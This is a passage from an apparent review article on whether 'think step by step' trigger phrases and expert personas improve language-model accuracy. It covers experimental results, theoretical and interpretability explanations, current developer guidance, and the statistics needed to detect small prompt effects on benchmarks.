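The split depends partly on what the model writes, so a user can't apply it before asking the question. But a user can usually tell whether a question will need a calculation.

Having a model write a program may work better than having it write out the calculation in words. Sprague and colleagues had models write a short Python program for each problem, then ran it on a computer. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B scored 94.4% with this method and 96.1% with step-by-step reasoning. On a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, the program method scored 68.0%, step-by-step reasoning 47.8% and a direct prompt 12.8%.

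### Tasks where writing out steps lowers accuracy

Some step-by-step prompts make answers worse. Putting thoughts into words can hurt people's performance too. In a 1990 experiment, people who described a face in words were then worse at picking it out. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used findings like this to predict where step-by-step prompts would hurt models.

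They proposed two conditions. Deliberation must hurt people at the task, and the reason it hurts them must also apply to a model. Three tasks met both:

- Artificial grammar. The model sees 15 made-up words that follow a hidden set of rules and decides whether a new word follows them too. The team built 100 grammars and 4,400 such questions. Half the new words broke the rules by one letter.
- Face recognition. The model sees a face and picks the same person out of five, all with the same age group, hair and eye color. There were 500 of these questions.
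- Rules with exceptions. The model sorts ten vehicles into two groups, gets feedback, and repeats the list until it makes no mistakes or has gone through it 15 times. One feature predicts the right group 80% of the time. Each vehicle also has a unique color, so the model can simply remember which color goes where.

The table shows results for the three models that did all three tasks.

| Model | Grammar, direct | Grammar, steps | Faces, direct | Faces, steps | Passes needed, direct | Passes needed, steps |
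|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% | 2.4 | 5.5 |

The vehicle task shows the problem most clearly. With a direct prompt, GPT-4o usually got every vehicle right by the second or third pass. With step-by-step reasoning, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score that the 80% rule produces, even though the right answers were in the conversation throughout.

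Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception on grammar, where it did slightly better with step-by-step reasoning, though the difference was not significant. All six models tested on faces did worse with reasoning, but two scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so their results are weak evidence of whether reasoning hurts.

Liu and colleagues put most emphasis on a 36-point gap between two models. On 440 of the grammar questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o with a direct prompt scored 94.0%. Because the models differ, the gap can't show how much reasoning lowered o1-preview's accuracy. But GPT-4o fell to 62.5% on the same questions when it reasoned step by step. The 440 questions seem to have been unusually easy for a direct prompt, because GPT-4o's direct-prompt score on the full set was 6.5 points lower.

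In three other tasks, deliberation hurts people for reasons that should not apply to a model. People who are briefly shown 48 facts about four apartments choose badly if they deliberate, probably because they can't remember all the facts, but a model has every fact in its prompt. When one apartment was clearly the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it 95% of the time with reasoning and 81% without. On a test of spotting logical contradictions, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 53% to 94%. On a visual puzzle about tilting cups of water, reasoning made no significant difference.

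The results do not fit the prediction perfectly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus mostly got worse at spotting contradictions when they reasoned, by up to 7.5 points. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse at choosing apartments, but only because it often finished its reasoning without giving an answer. The researchers also had to adapt the human experiments for models, and they acknowledge that different versions might have given different results. The six tasks don't show how often step-by-step prompting does harm in ordinary use, because the researchers chose them either as likely to show harm or to test the limits of the idea.

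### Models that reason without being asked

A trigger phrase is useful only if the model would otherwise not have reasoned, and chat models soon began to reason by themselves. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) gave models questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Accuracy rose abruptly with ChatGPT, which worked through the questions in steps without being asked. The paper also tested ChatGPT without the steps by telling it to give the shortest possible answer and not explain it. It did somewhat worse but still solved most of the questions.

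A direct prompt now has to tell the model to answer immediately. Sprague and colleagues used instructions such as "Only write the answer", then measured where in the reply the answer appeared to check that the model had followed them.

This choice of baseline greatly changes the apparent value of the trigger phrase. In the 2023 role-play tests, ChatGPT scored 76.0% on GSM8K when given only the question and 79.6% with the trigger phrase, a gain of 3.6 points. In Sprague and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini scored 31.8% when told to answer at once and 94.1% when told to reason step by step, a gain of 62 points. The models differ, but most of the gap comes from the baselines, because ChatGPT was already reasoning when given only the question. Reasoning remained very valuable for arithmetic, but the phrase lost most of its value because models reasoned without it.

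Reasoning models may keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which models ignored such instructions or resumed reasoning after being given the correct answer. A clean baseline therefore needs a setting that turns reasoning off, rather than an instruction in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a reasoning mode called "none". Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has no such setting. Developers can only set an effort level, and the model decides how much to reason based on that level and the difficulty of the question.

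According to Anthropic, instructions in the prompt can still change how often its models choose to reason, and it supplies sample wording for discouraging them from doing so. A trigger phrase might therefore still raise accuracy at a low effort level, by prompting reasoning on questions that the model would otherwise have answered at once. At a high effort level, the phrase would trigger little additional reasoning.

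The most direct evidence on reasoning models comes from the ReasonLab tests of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, where a trigger phrase with a profession added changed accuracy by at most about half a point. Many other 2026 studies vary the reasoning itself. *BrainBench* (2026), whose models include Claude Opus 4.6, turned extended reasoning on and off for commonsense questions. Reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really meant, where a literal reading gives the wrong answer. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and on simple physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. The pattern resembles the one in Liu and colleagues' tasks, but *BrainBench* tested the effect of turning reasoning on, not of adding a trigger phrase.

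### When more reasoning stops helping

Researchers call excessive reasoning "overthinking". Studies typically find that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, then peaks and falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews several such studies, including one by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which the best length was shorter for more capable models. If that holds generally, a phrase that makes a strong model reason for longer is more likely to push it past the peak than toward it.

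Long reasoning often goes with wrong answers. *The Deterministic Horizon* also cites a 2025 study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones. This alone is weak evidence that the extra reasoning does harm, because a model reasons longer on hard questions and gets more of them wrong.

Limiting the reasoning is a better test, and *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) did this on questions about what other people believe or intend. Accuracy was best with a moderate amount of reasoning, and capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced the damage from long searches and needless self-correction. The models also tended to start from the answer options and look for reasons to justify one. Telling them to reason first and then match their conclusion to the options made them harder to mislead with a wrong option.

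### What the extra text costs

Longer replies take more time to write and cost more. Sprague and colleagues recorded how far into each reply the answer began, which gives a rough measure of both. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini's answers began at about the 19th character with a few-shot direct prompt and at about the 392nd with few-shot step-by-step prompting, while accuracy rose from 77.8% to 82.3%. On the murder mysteries, the answer began after nearly 2,000 characters instead of 8, and accuracy rose by 6.4 points.

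Whether this is worthwhile depends on the question. On GSM8K, a few hundred extra characters took a model from usually wrong to nearly always right. On commonsense questions, the extra text gained about one more correct answer per 100. Sprague and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give direct and step-by-step prompting the same amount of computation, for example by sampling many answers with the direct prompt and taking a vote.

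Reasoning models make the cost harder to see. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, pointed out that o1-preview and o1-mini were slower and more expensive in exchange for better reasoning, and that some of their tokens were hidden from the user. The 2026 survey of reasoning models reports that on trivial problems these models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models, with almost no gain in accuracy. Asking them to think more about such problems would cost even more.

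### What the developers now advise

Model developers used to recommend the trigger phrase. An earlier page of Anthropic's documentation included a prompt that asked a "financial advisor" to choose between a stock and a bond for a client who needed the money in five years, and ended with "Think step-by-step." Anthropic praised the result for its exact figures and attention to risk, and called the recommendation more confident and easier to justify. Anthropic was judging how thorough the answer was, not whether it was right, and the prompt combined a role with the trigger phrase.

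Current advice relies much less on the phrase, and Anthropic recommends it only as a fallback. For reasoning models, the company recommends a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" over a hand-written list of steps, because the model's own reasoning is often better than a plan written by a person. It also suggests asking the model to check its answer before finishing, which it says reliably catches errors in code and mathematics. Claude Opus 5 is an exception because it already checks its work, and the instruction makes it check too much.

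OpenAI's warning against "think step by step" appears in its guide for o3 and o4-mini, which it now files with its legacy documentation. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells developers to describe the result they want and avoid step-by-step process guidance "unless the exact path matters". The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* adds that instructions left over from older prompts can introduce noise and make answers mechanical. This advice is mainly about prescribing steps, so it applies more clearly to prompts like Plan-and-Solve than to the trigger phrase, which prescribes none. A trigger can still be useful when reasoning is off. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* reports OpenAI's claim that targeted prompts can make GPT-5.1 reason more carefully even in the "none" mode.

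Google's *Thinking prompting guide* for Gemini similarly recommends starting with a general instruction and looking at the model's initial reasoning before adding anything. For quick answers, Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* suggests a low thinking level and an instruction such as "think silently", which is almost the opposite of the 2022 phrase. The same guide strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse results on hard mathematics. Repeating the 2022 trigger tests on Gemini 3 with greedy decoding, as in the original tests, might therefore measure the effect of the low temperature as well as that of the phrase.

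The companies publish almost no figures with this advice. OpenAI doesn't say how often or by how much the trigger phrase hurts its reasoning models. Independent evidence supports the advice in general, since reasoning models gain little from being told to reason and can lose accuracy by reasoning too long, but there is weaker evidence that the phrase itself does harm. Anthropic tells developers to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model, and to test it again before using it on another. GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 are already newer than the models described in the GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 guides.

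Advice on roles has changed less. Anthropic still recommends them, though no longer for accuracy, and says that even a one-sentence role makes a difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* noted that role definitions had returned to the top of OpenAI's suggested prompt structure after some people had dismissed them as outdated. Schmid's *Gemini 3 Prompting*, a guide on a personal site, recommends putting them in the system instruction or at the top of the prompt.

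Controlled tests of personas support using roles to set tone and style. They don't support Anthropic's older promise that roles improve accuracy, because fixed expert roles rarely raised scores on questions with an answer key. Recommending a role is therefore consistent with the evidence, as long as developers don't expect it to add to the model's knowledge.

On GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI now places text from the "instructions" field of its main programming interface after the user's input, so a persona written there would follow the question instead of introducing it. Putting the role first worked better in Khan and colleagues' tests on older models. To get that order on GPT-6.2, a developer has to put the role in a developer message at the start of the input.

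## Explanations of how triggers and personas act on a model

Step-by-step prompts help mostly with mathematics, logic and symbolic puzzles, and fixed expert roles rarely change accuracy. Proofs and controlled experiments support the explanations of how written steps help. The explanations of how personas work are more speculative, though some researchers have begun to test them by examining models' internals.

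### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers once for each token they write. A layer can do many operations at the same time, but an operation that depends on another's result generally has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations the model can do in sequence before it writes the next token.

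Take the expression (((2 + 3) × 4) − 6) ÷ 7. After the first addition, each operation needs the result of the one before it. Under a direct prompt, the model has to do all four in one pass through the stack. With written steps, it can do one per line:

- ((5 × 4) − 6) ÷ 7
- (20 − 6) ÷ 7
- 14 ÷ 7
- 2

Each line written becomes part of the input for the next line, so the model starts every operation with the previous result written out.

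Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved theorems about expressions like this, using arithmetic modulo a prime so that every number fits in one token. For any fixed number of layers, some expressions are too long for a transformer to evaluate directly, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. But if the transformer writes out the steps, five layers and a constant width are enough for expressions of any length. The same is true of systems of linear equations, except that four layers are enough.

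The impossibility half of this result depends on the unproved assumption that the problem classes TC0 and NC1 differ. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve every TC0 problem, while NC1 problems may need a number of layers that grows slowly with input length. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but proving it would require a kind of result that *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* still described as a central open problem in June 2026.

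Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a limit that needs no such assumption. Without writing out intermediate steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can't compute whether an arbitrarily long string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. Coin Flip is the same problem, since the coin ends up heads if people turned it over an even number of times. Writing one step per symbol removes the limit. More generally, a transformer that writes about T steps can compute the output of any circuit with T logic gates. At each step it looks up the next gate's inputs in the text so far, then computes and writes down the gate's output.

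Very short chains add little power. If a model writes only 10 yes-or-no tokens about an input of 1,000 symbols, those tokens have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values, and a wide enough transformer could check all of them in parallel without writing any. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) concludes that chains need to grow in proportion to the input's length, not its logarithm, to help much with sequential problems. The chain also has to carry intermediate results, which is how Li and colleagues explain why a row of dots did not help the models in the 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues.

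They also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. One was to work out the result of a series of rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote out the steps solved it, while models that didn't mostly stayed around 20% accuracy, the same as guessing, even when their training data included the correct intermediate results as targets. The advantage of written steps therefore did not come from extra information in training. Addition modulo 7, which a transformer can do largely in parallel, depended much less on written steps, and shallow models managed moderately long sums without them.

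The theorems describe what a transformer with ideal parameters could do on very long inputs. They are consistent with the small gains on recall questions, which involve little sequential computation, but they don't explain why a large model would fail a two-step word problem. They also apply to written steps whatever prompts the model to write them, which is consistent with the phrase's small effect on reasoning models.

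### Facts that never appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, propose an explanation that applies even to short problems. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia article on France names the capital, and the article on Paris describes the city's climate, but few texts connect France directly to the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can combine two links it saw often in training.

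A probability example shows the benefit of reasoning through an intermediate step. Suppose that when A is true, B is true 90% of the time. C is true 80% of the time when B is true and 10% when it isn't, and A affects C only through B. The chance of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. A learner that has seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C, can work this out by going through B, while its direct answer would be a guess.

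Prystawski and colleagues proved that estimating through intermediate variables reduces error for a simplified learner that sees only neighboring pairs in a chain of variables and is slightly biased toward uniform guessing. For a distant pair, the learner's direct estimate is a uniform guess. Its estimate through the intermediate variables is a weighted average of the truth and a uniform guess. If the weight on the truth is λ, the squared error is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct estimate, or 9% of it when λ is 0.7.

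They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training sample showed only a cluster of neighboring variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. When asked about those pairs, the models gave much better estimates if they first generated values for other variables than if they answered directly. The models chose these variables themselves and did about as well as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

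The controls support the explanation. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help. Intermediate steps made little difference when training samples included nearly all the variables at once, or when the clusters grouped variables that had little influence on each other. Direct answers were almost perfect for pairs of variables that had often appeared together in training.

This predicts that a trigger phrase will help when the answer combines facts from different texts, but not when a single text contains it. Questions about machine failures could be of either kind. A model trained on a table linking a failure to a sensor doesn't need reasoning steps. A model that hasn't seen the table can reason from how the machine works, but it may reach a plausible answer that the table doesn't list, as with the blocked fuel filter.

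The artificial worlds are far simpler than language, and Prystawski and colleagues say their results apply better to zero-shot prompts than to prompts with worked examples.

### Chains of thought without a trigger

Both explanations assume that a model can produce useful reasoning steps. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found that models often can without being asked. They gave pre-trained models a bare question, tried each of the ten most probable first tokens instead of only the top one, and continued from each with greedy decoding.

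One question was to find the price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. With greedy decoding, PaLM 2-L immediately gave the wrong answer, $60. When decoding started from the tenth-ranked first token instead, the model wrote out a solution and reached the right answer, $64.

To choose among the ten continuations, Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence in its final answer. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the positions in the answer. The average gap was 0.994 for the worked solution and 0.029 for the greedy answer. For the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the most confident continuations contained a chain of thought. The table shows accuracy on the full GSM8K test set.

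| Method | Mistral 7B | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no trigger | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Vote over ten ordinary samples, no trigger | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Most confident of ten first tokens, no trigger | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Greedy decoding with the trigger phrase | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Vote over ten samples with the trigger phrase | 39.4% | 85.3% |

Ordinary sampling helped little because the models strongly preferred to start with an answer. This is good evidence that the trigger phrase mostly selects a behavior the model already has. The phrase may do somewhat more, since on PaLM 2-L it beat the search over first tokens by 12 points with only one attempt per question. The search could also have missed good chains that start with a less likely token or branch off later.

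In another test, models had to say whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year. PaLM 2-L got 57% right with greedy decoding and 95% with the search, because the better continuations gave the year before the answer. With greedy decoding, larger PaLM 2 models did no better than smaller ones. The task has only two steps, so the number of layers probably isn't the obstacle. The locality explanation fits better, since texts often give a person's birth year but rarely say whether it was even.

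The search worked much less well on longer or more artificial problems. On Coin Flip, accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, from 53% to 57% with three, and from 48% to 55% with four. The last two gains are within the sampling error for 100 questions. The model wrote out the steps but lost track of the coin. A phrase that selects an existing behavior can't help much when the model performs that behavior badly.

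Instruction training seems to make models more likely to reason step by step without a trigger. With greedy decoding and no trigger, the instruction-trained version of PaLM 2-L scored 67.8% on GSM8K, about twice the pre-trained version's score. This explains why the trigger phrase became less useful as chat models improved.

*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) goes further and argues that step-by-step prompts only constrain a model to imitate reasoning patterns from its training data. This argument is theoretical and compatible with the results on serial computation, because a step that a model writes by imitation still stores an intermediate result the model can use.

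*How does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025) compared the internal activity of two models from the open Pythia family using sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many separate features. A chain-of-thought prompt concentrated the activity in fewer neurons, especially in the larger model. In the smaller model, which has 70 million parameters, the pattern of features stayed much the same. This is consistent with the trigger phrase's failure on small models, but a change in activity is not evidence of better reasoning.

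### Three hypotheses about personas

A persona adds no written steps unless it changes how the model writes, so the theories above say little about it. Three hypotheses are common:

- Expert text. A model learns from text by many kinds of authors, and an expert persona steers it toward what an expert would write. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) offers a basis for this. It proposes that models group similar authors into personas and use them to tell true statements from false ones.
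- Style. A persona changes tone, vocabulary, format and length, but not what the model knows or how well it reasons.
- Competition with recall. A persona makes the model spend capacity on following instructions that it would otherwise use to retrieve facts. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* suggests this as a possible reason for its lower MMLU scores.

| Hypothesis | Prediction for knowledge questions | Prediction for multi-step questions |
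|---|---|---|
| Expert text | A matching expert beats no role, and a novice does worse | Better methods and fewer mistakes, even if the model already writes out its steps |
| Style | No change when the reply is only a letter | A gain only if the role makes the model write steps it would have skipped |
| Competition with recall | A loss, and a larger one with a longer persona | A loss, since mathematics and logic also depend on what the model learned in pre-training |

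The style hypothesis fits most of the scores so far, since matching a role to the subject hardly mattered and the biggest early gains came from roles that implicitly triggered reasoning. Tailored personas are the main exception, but they also contained information about the question.

### What a persona changes inside a model

Each layer of a model produces lists of numbers called activations. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy the activations of one component from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes.

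Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, applied activation patching to MMLU, mainly with Llama 3.2 1B. Their personas were kinds of student, such as "good student" or "Asian student", so the prompts in each pair differed by a single word. For each pair of personas, they took the questions that the model answered correctly only with the first persona, then patched activations from the first persona's run into the second's.

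The patches with the largest effects were in the early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and in the middle attention layers, which move information between tokens. Patching only the persona word in the first feed-forward layer had nearly as large an effect as patching that whole layer. Early layers apparently process the meaning of the persona word, and attention layers carry that meaning to the answer.

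This is evidence against the strictest version of the style hypothesis, because the persona affected the choice of a letter even when the model wrote no prose. Negatively described students did significantly worse than positively described ones, but the probability of the correct answer differed by only 0.27 percentage points on average. Shifts that small probably change an answer only when two options are almost tied. None of the personas was a profession, and the models had at most 3 billion parameters.

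*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) studied occupational roles in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers recorded each model's activations as it answered 90 questions in a role, then subtracted its activations on the same questions without a role. The average difference is a role vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents the role.

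A persona prompt does more than tell the model the subject. The vectors were distinct even for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, who share most of their subject knowledge. A role's vector also looked similar whether the team built it from questions inside or outside the role's field. On Qwen, the cosine similarity between these two versions was 0.79, versus 0.37 for different roles (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

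The team then added the vectors to the activations while the models wrote answers without a role prompt. On Qwen, the share of answers that a judge model rated as fully in role rose from 9.3% to 32.0%, close to the result with an ordinary role prompt. A random vector of the same size had no clear effect. On Llama, the gain was at most 7 points. These scores measure how well a model plays a role, not whether its answers are right, so they support the style hypothesis's claim that personas change expression but don't test its claim that knowledge stays the same.

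Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lay along one direction shared by all six roles. That direction could represent a move away from the model's default character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the default assistant persona corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that prompts can push a model away from it. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues haven't compared the two directions, so the connection is a guess. If correct, it could help explain why police officer and farmer personas raised ChatGPT's math scores about as much as a mathematician persona did.

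### Adding a role without a prompt

Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, built role vectors for 29 occupations and tested whether adding them improved accuracy on 2,457 MMLU questions. They report gains in the subjects that matched the occupations. On Qwen-7B-Chat, the doctor vector raised accuracy in medicine from 62% to about 65%, and the mathematician vector raised accuracy in mathematics from 24% to 30%.

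This is only weak evidence for the expert-text hypothesis. The team chose the best layer and token position for each vector using the same questions it reported results on, which inflates the scores. Baseline accuracy in mathematics was about the same as guessing among four options. The electronics technician vector improved mathematics accuracy as much as the mathematician vector did, and the psychologist vector did not improve psychology accuracy.

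The vectors may not represent roles either. Potertì and colleagues built them from requests that someone in each role might send to a chatbot, so a chemist vector may mostly encode chemistry as a topic. When another model interpreted the vectors that improved scores in the matching subject, it recognized the intended role in only 16% of them. Removing a vector often lowered accuracy across subjects. Without the financial analyst vector, accuracy fell by more than half in economics and by two thirds in medicine.

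In *ExpertSteer* (2025), steering Llama 3.1 8B with vectors from its own activations raised its score on medical MMLU questions from 60.99 to 62.98, while vectors from an outside expert model raised it to 66.23. The larger gain came from a model with different training, and a persona prompt can't supply that training.

There may be more room for improvement on reasoning. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (not the Wang of the Plan-and-Solve team), who steered models with features taken from role prompts, such as a mathematics teacher prompt. On arithmetic and commonsense questions, steering beat the role prompt itself in most settings. A teacher feature could easily work by making the model write out its steps, so the result fits the style hypothesis as well as the expert-text one.

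The evidence from inside models that personas compete with recall is indirect. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that a model's main stream of activations mixes persona with knowledge and truthfulness, so adding a persona vector there also amplifies irrelevant information and makes the text less coherent. The study traced personas to one attention layer and a few of its components, and recommends intervening there instead. This shows how a persona could disturb recall, but adding a vector to a model's activations is a cruder intervention than writing a sentence in its prompt.

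The strongest argument for competition is that longer personas lowered MMLU scores more in the California study, but that study scored answers by letter probabilities, which makes the result hard to interpret. None of these experiments combined the two parts of a direct test: comparing an expert persona with an equally long instruction that assigns no role, and measuring whether the persona weakens the components that retrieve the relevant fact.

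## How small a difference a benchmark test can detect

The persona effects in the large controlled tests were often smaller than one percentage point. A benchmark can detect an effect that small only if it has enough questions. The number it needs depends on how often the two prompts being compared get different results on the same question.

### Counting the discordant questions

In the earlier example, a direct prompt scores 55% and a persona prompt scores 58%. If both prompts instead answer the same 1,000 questions, each question falls into one of four groups.

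| | Persona right | Persona wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct right | 515 | 35 | 550 |
| Direct wrong | 65 | 385 | 450 |
| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

On 900 questions the two prompts did equally well or equally badly, so those questions can't show which prompt is better. The other 100 are discordant. If the persona had no effect, each discordant question would be as likely to favor one prompt as the other, and the split would be close to 50–50. McNemar's test, named after Quinn McNemar, who published it in 1947, measures how far the split is from even. If b and c are the two discordant counts, the usual formula, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, is

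χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic is 29² / 100 = 8.41. Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and 8.41 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004.

The formula is an approximation that works poorly for small counts. *evalci*, a software library for comparing test results (Chandrahas, 2026), switches to an exact calculation below 25 discordant questions, treating each one as a coin toss. A fair coin tossed 12 times produces a split at least as uneven as 9–3 about 15% of the time, so a 9–3 split is weak evidence of a real difference.

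The same counts give a standard error for the difference, as in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026):

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

In the example, the standard error is 1.0 point, so the 95% interval for the persona's gain is about 1 to 5 points. With a separate set of 1,000 questions for each prompt, the interval was −1 to +7 points.

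The two scores alone are not enough to run the test. If the persona had fixed 165 questions and broken 135, the scores would still be 55% and 58%, but χ² would be 2.80 and the gain would not be significant (p = 0.09). Most persona studies publish only the scores, but Kim and colleagues give question-level results from an unnamed model on four question sets.

| Question set | Questions | Persona fixed | Persona broke | Discordant share | p-value |
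|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT | 254 | 40 | 35 | 30% | 0.64 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 282 | 236 | 23% | 0.048 |
| Shuffled Objects | 750 | 136 | 97 | 31% | 0.013 |
| Coin Flip | 500 | 20 | 90 | 22% | below 0.0001 |

### How many questions a test needs

Miller gives a general formula for planning a comparison. For two prompts that each answer every question once, it simplifies to

n = 7.84 d / δ²

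where d is the share of discordant questions and δ is the true difference to detect, both as fractions. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test will find a real difference of size δ four times out of five. The d is there because each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference, and the variance of those values is about d when the difference is small.

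| Discordant share | To detect 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,800 | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,740 | 630 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 2,600 | 940 |

Solving the formula for δ gives the smallest difference that a test of n questions can reliably detect, δ = 2.8 √(d/n). A test with 198 questions, the size of the hardest part of the GPQA science set, can detect a difference of about 6 points if 10% of the questions are discordant.

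Miller's own example with 198 questions is more pessimistic. It assumes much more random variation in the answers, equivalent to a discordant share of over 40%, and gives a detectable difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. (The example uses a variance of 1/9 where its stated assumptions give 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.8 and 6.8 points.)

"Let's think step by step" raised PaLM's GSM8K score by 30 points, a difference that a few dozen questions would have been enough to detect. The Danish medical screening used 100 questions per phrase. If 30% were discordant, it could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, and its best phrase led the direct prompt by 9 points.

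Zheng and colleagues found that matching a role to the subject raised accuracy by about 0.4 points. Detecting a gain that small in a single comparison would take about 49,000 questions, even if only 10% of them were answered correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under the other. The full MMLU has 14,042. The 0.4-point estimate is usable only because it pools many roles and models. By the same formula, the smallest change that the 2,667 machine-failure questions can detect on one model is 1.7 to 3 points. The Llama results therefore rule out a large benefit from "as a reliability engineer", but a gain of one point could have gone undetected.

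### Why the real error is larger

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many of the machine-failure questions share a template or a table row, so a prompt that changes how the model reads one of them may change many answers together. If results within groups of m questions have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 questions per row and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 1.9, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,650 questions instead of 870.

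Correlations in real benchmarks can be much stronger. On MGSM, which has the same math problems in ten languages, Miller found a standard error 1.9 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a reading test, it was only 1.1 times. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated groups of related questions and got ratios of 1.4 to 2.1. These ratios are for the score of a single model. Related questions affect a comparison of two prompts only if their results change together when the prompt changes, and that correlation may be weaker.

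The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. A program draws table rows at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between the prompts, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

#### Variation between runs

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), models had to reject engineering items that contained a flaw. On one group of 18 items, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the second, but 7 of the 18 verdicts (39%) changed between runs even though the prompts were identical. This was the least stable of eight groups. Across all eight, which also included results from Gemini 3.8 Flash and items without a flaw, about 8% of the verdicts changed.

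A persona test should run the no-persona prompt twice to measure how much the answers vary between identical runs. If those two runs disagree on 20% of the questions, and the persona and no-persona prompts disagree on 22%, the persona has changed few answers beyond that variation.

The discordant count includes random changes of this kind, so McNemar's test allows for them, but they raise the number of questions needed. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question then cut the variance of a score by a third, and four cut it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

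The test does not account for shifts that affect a whole run. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. It also warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which such technical variation moved scores by up to nine points at temperature zero. A tester who runs all the persona prompts on Monday and all the others on Friday could mistake such a shift for a persona effect. Alternating the two prompts within one session avoids most of the problem.

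#### Many phrases at once

At the 5% level, one in 20 tests of useless phrases will look significant. If 29 useless phrases were each tested independently against the direct prompt, the chance of at least one false positive would be 77%. The chance is somewhat lower when the tests share questions, because they are then not independent. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, the six comparisons among four equally good models produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests.

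A common remedy is Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After this correction to the four question sets above, the Coin Flip loss and the Shuffled Objects gain remain significant (the latter at 0.04), but the p-value for StrategyQA rises from 0.048 to 0.10.

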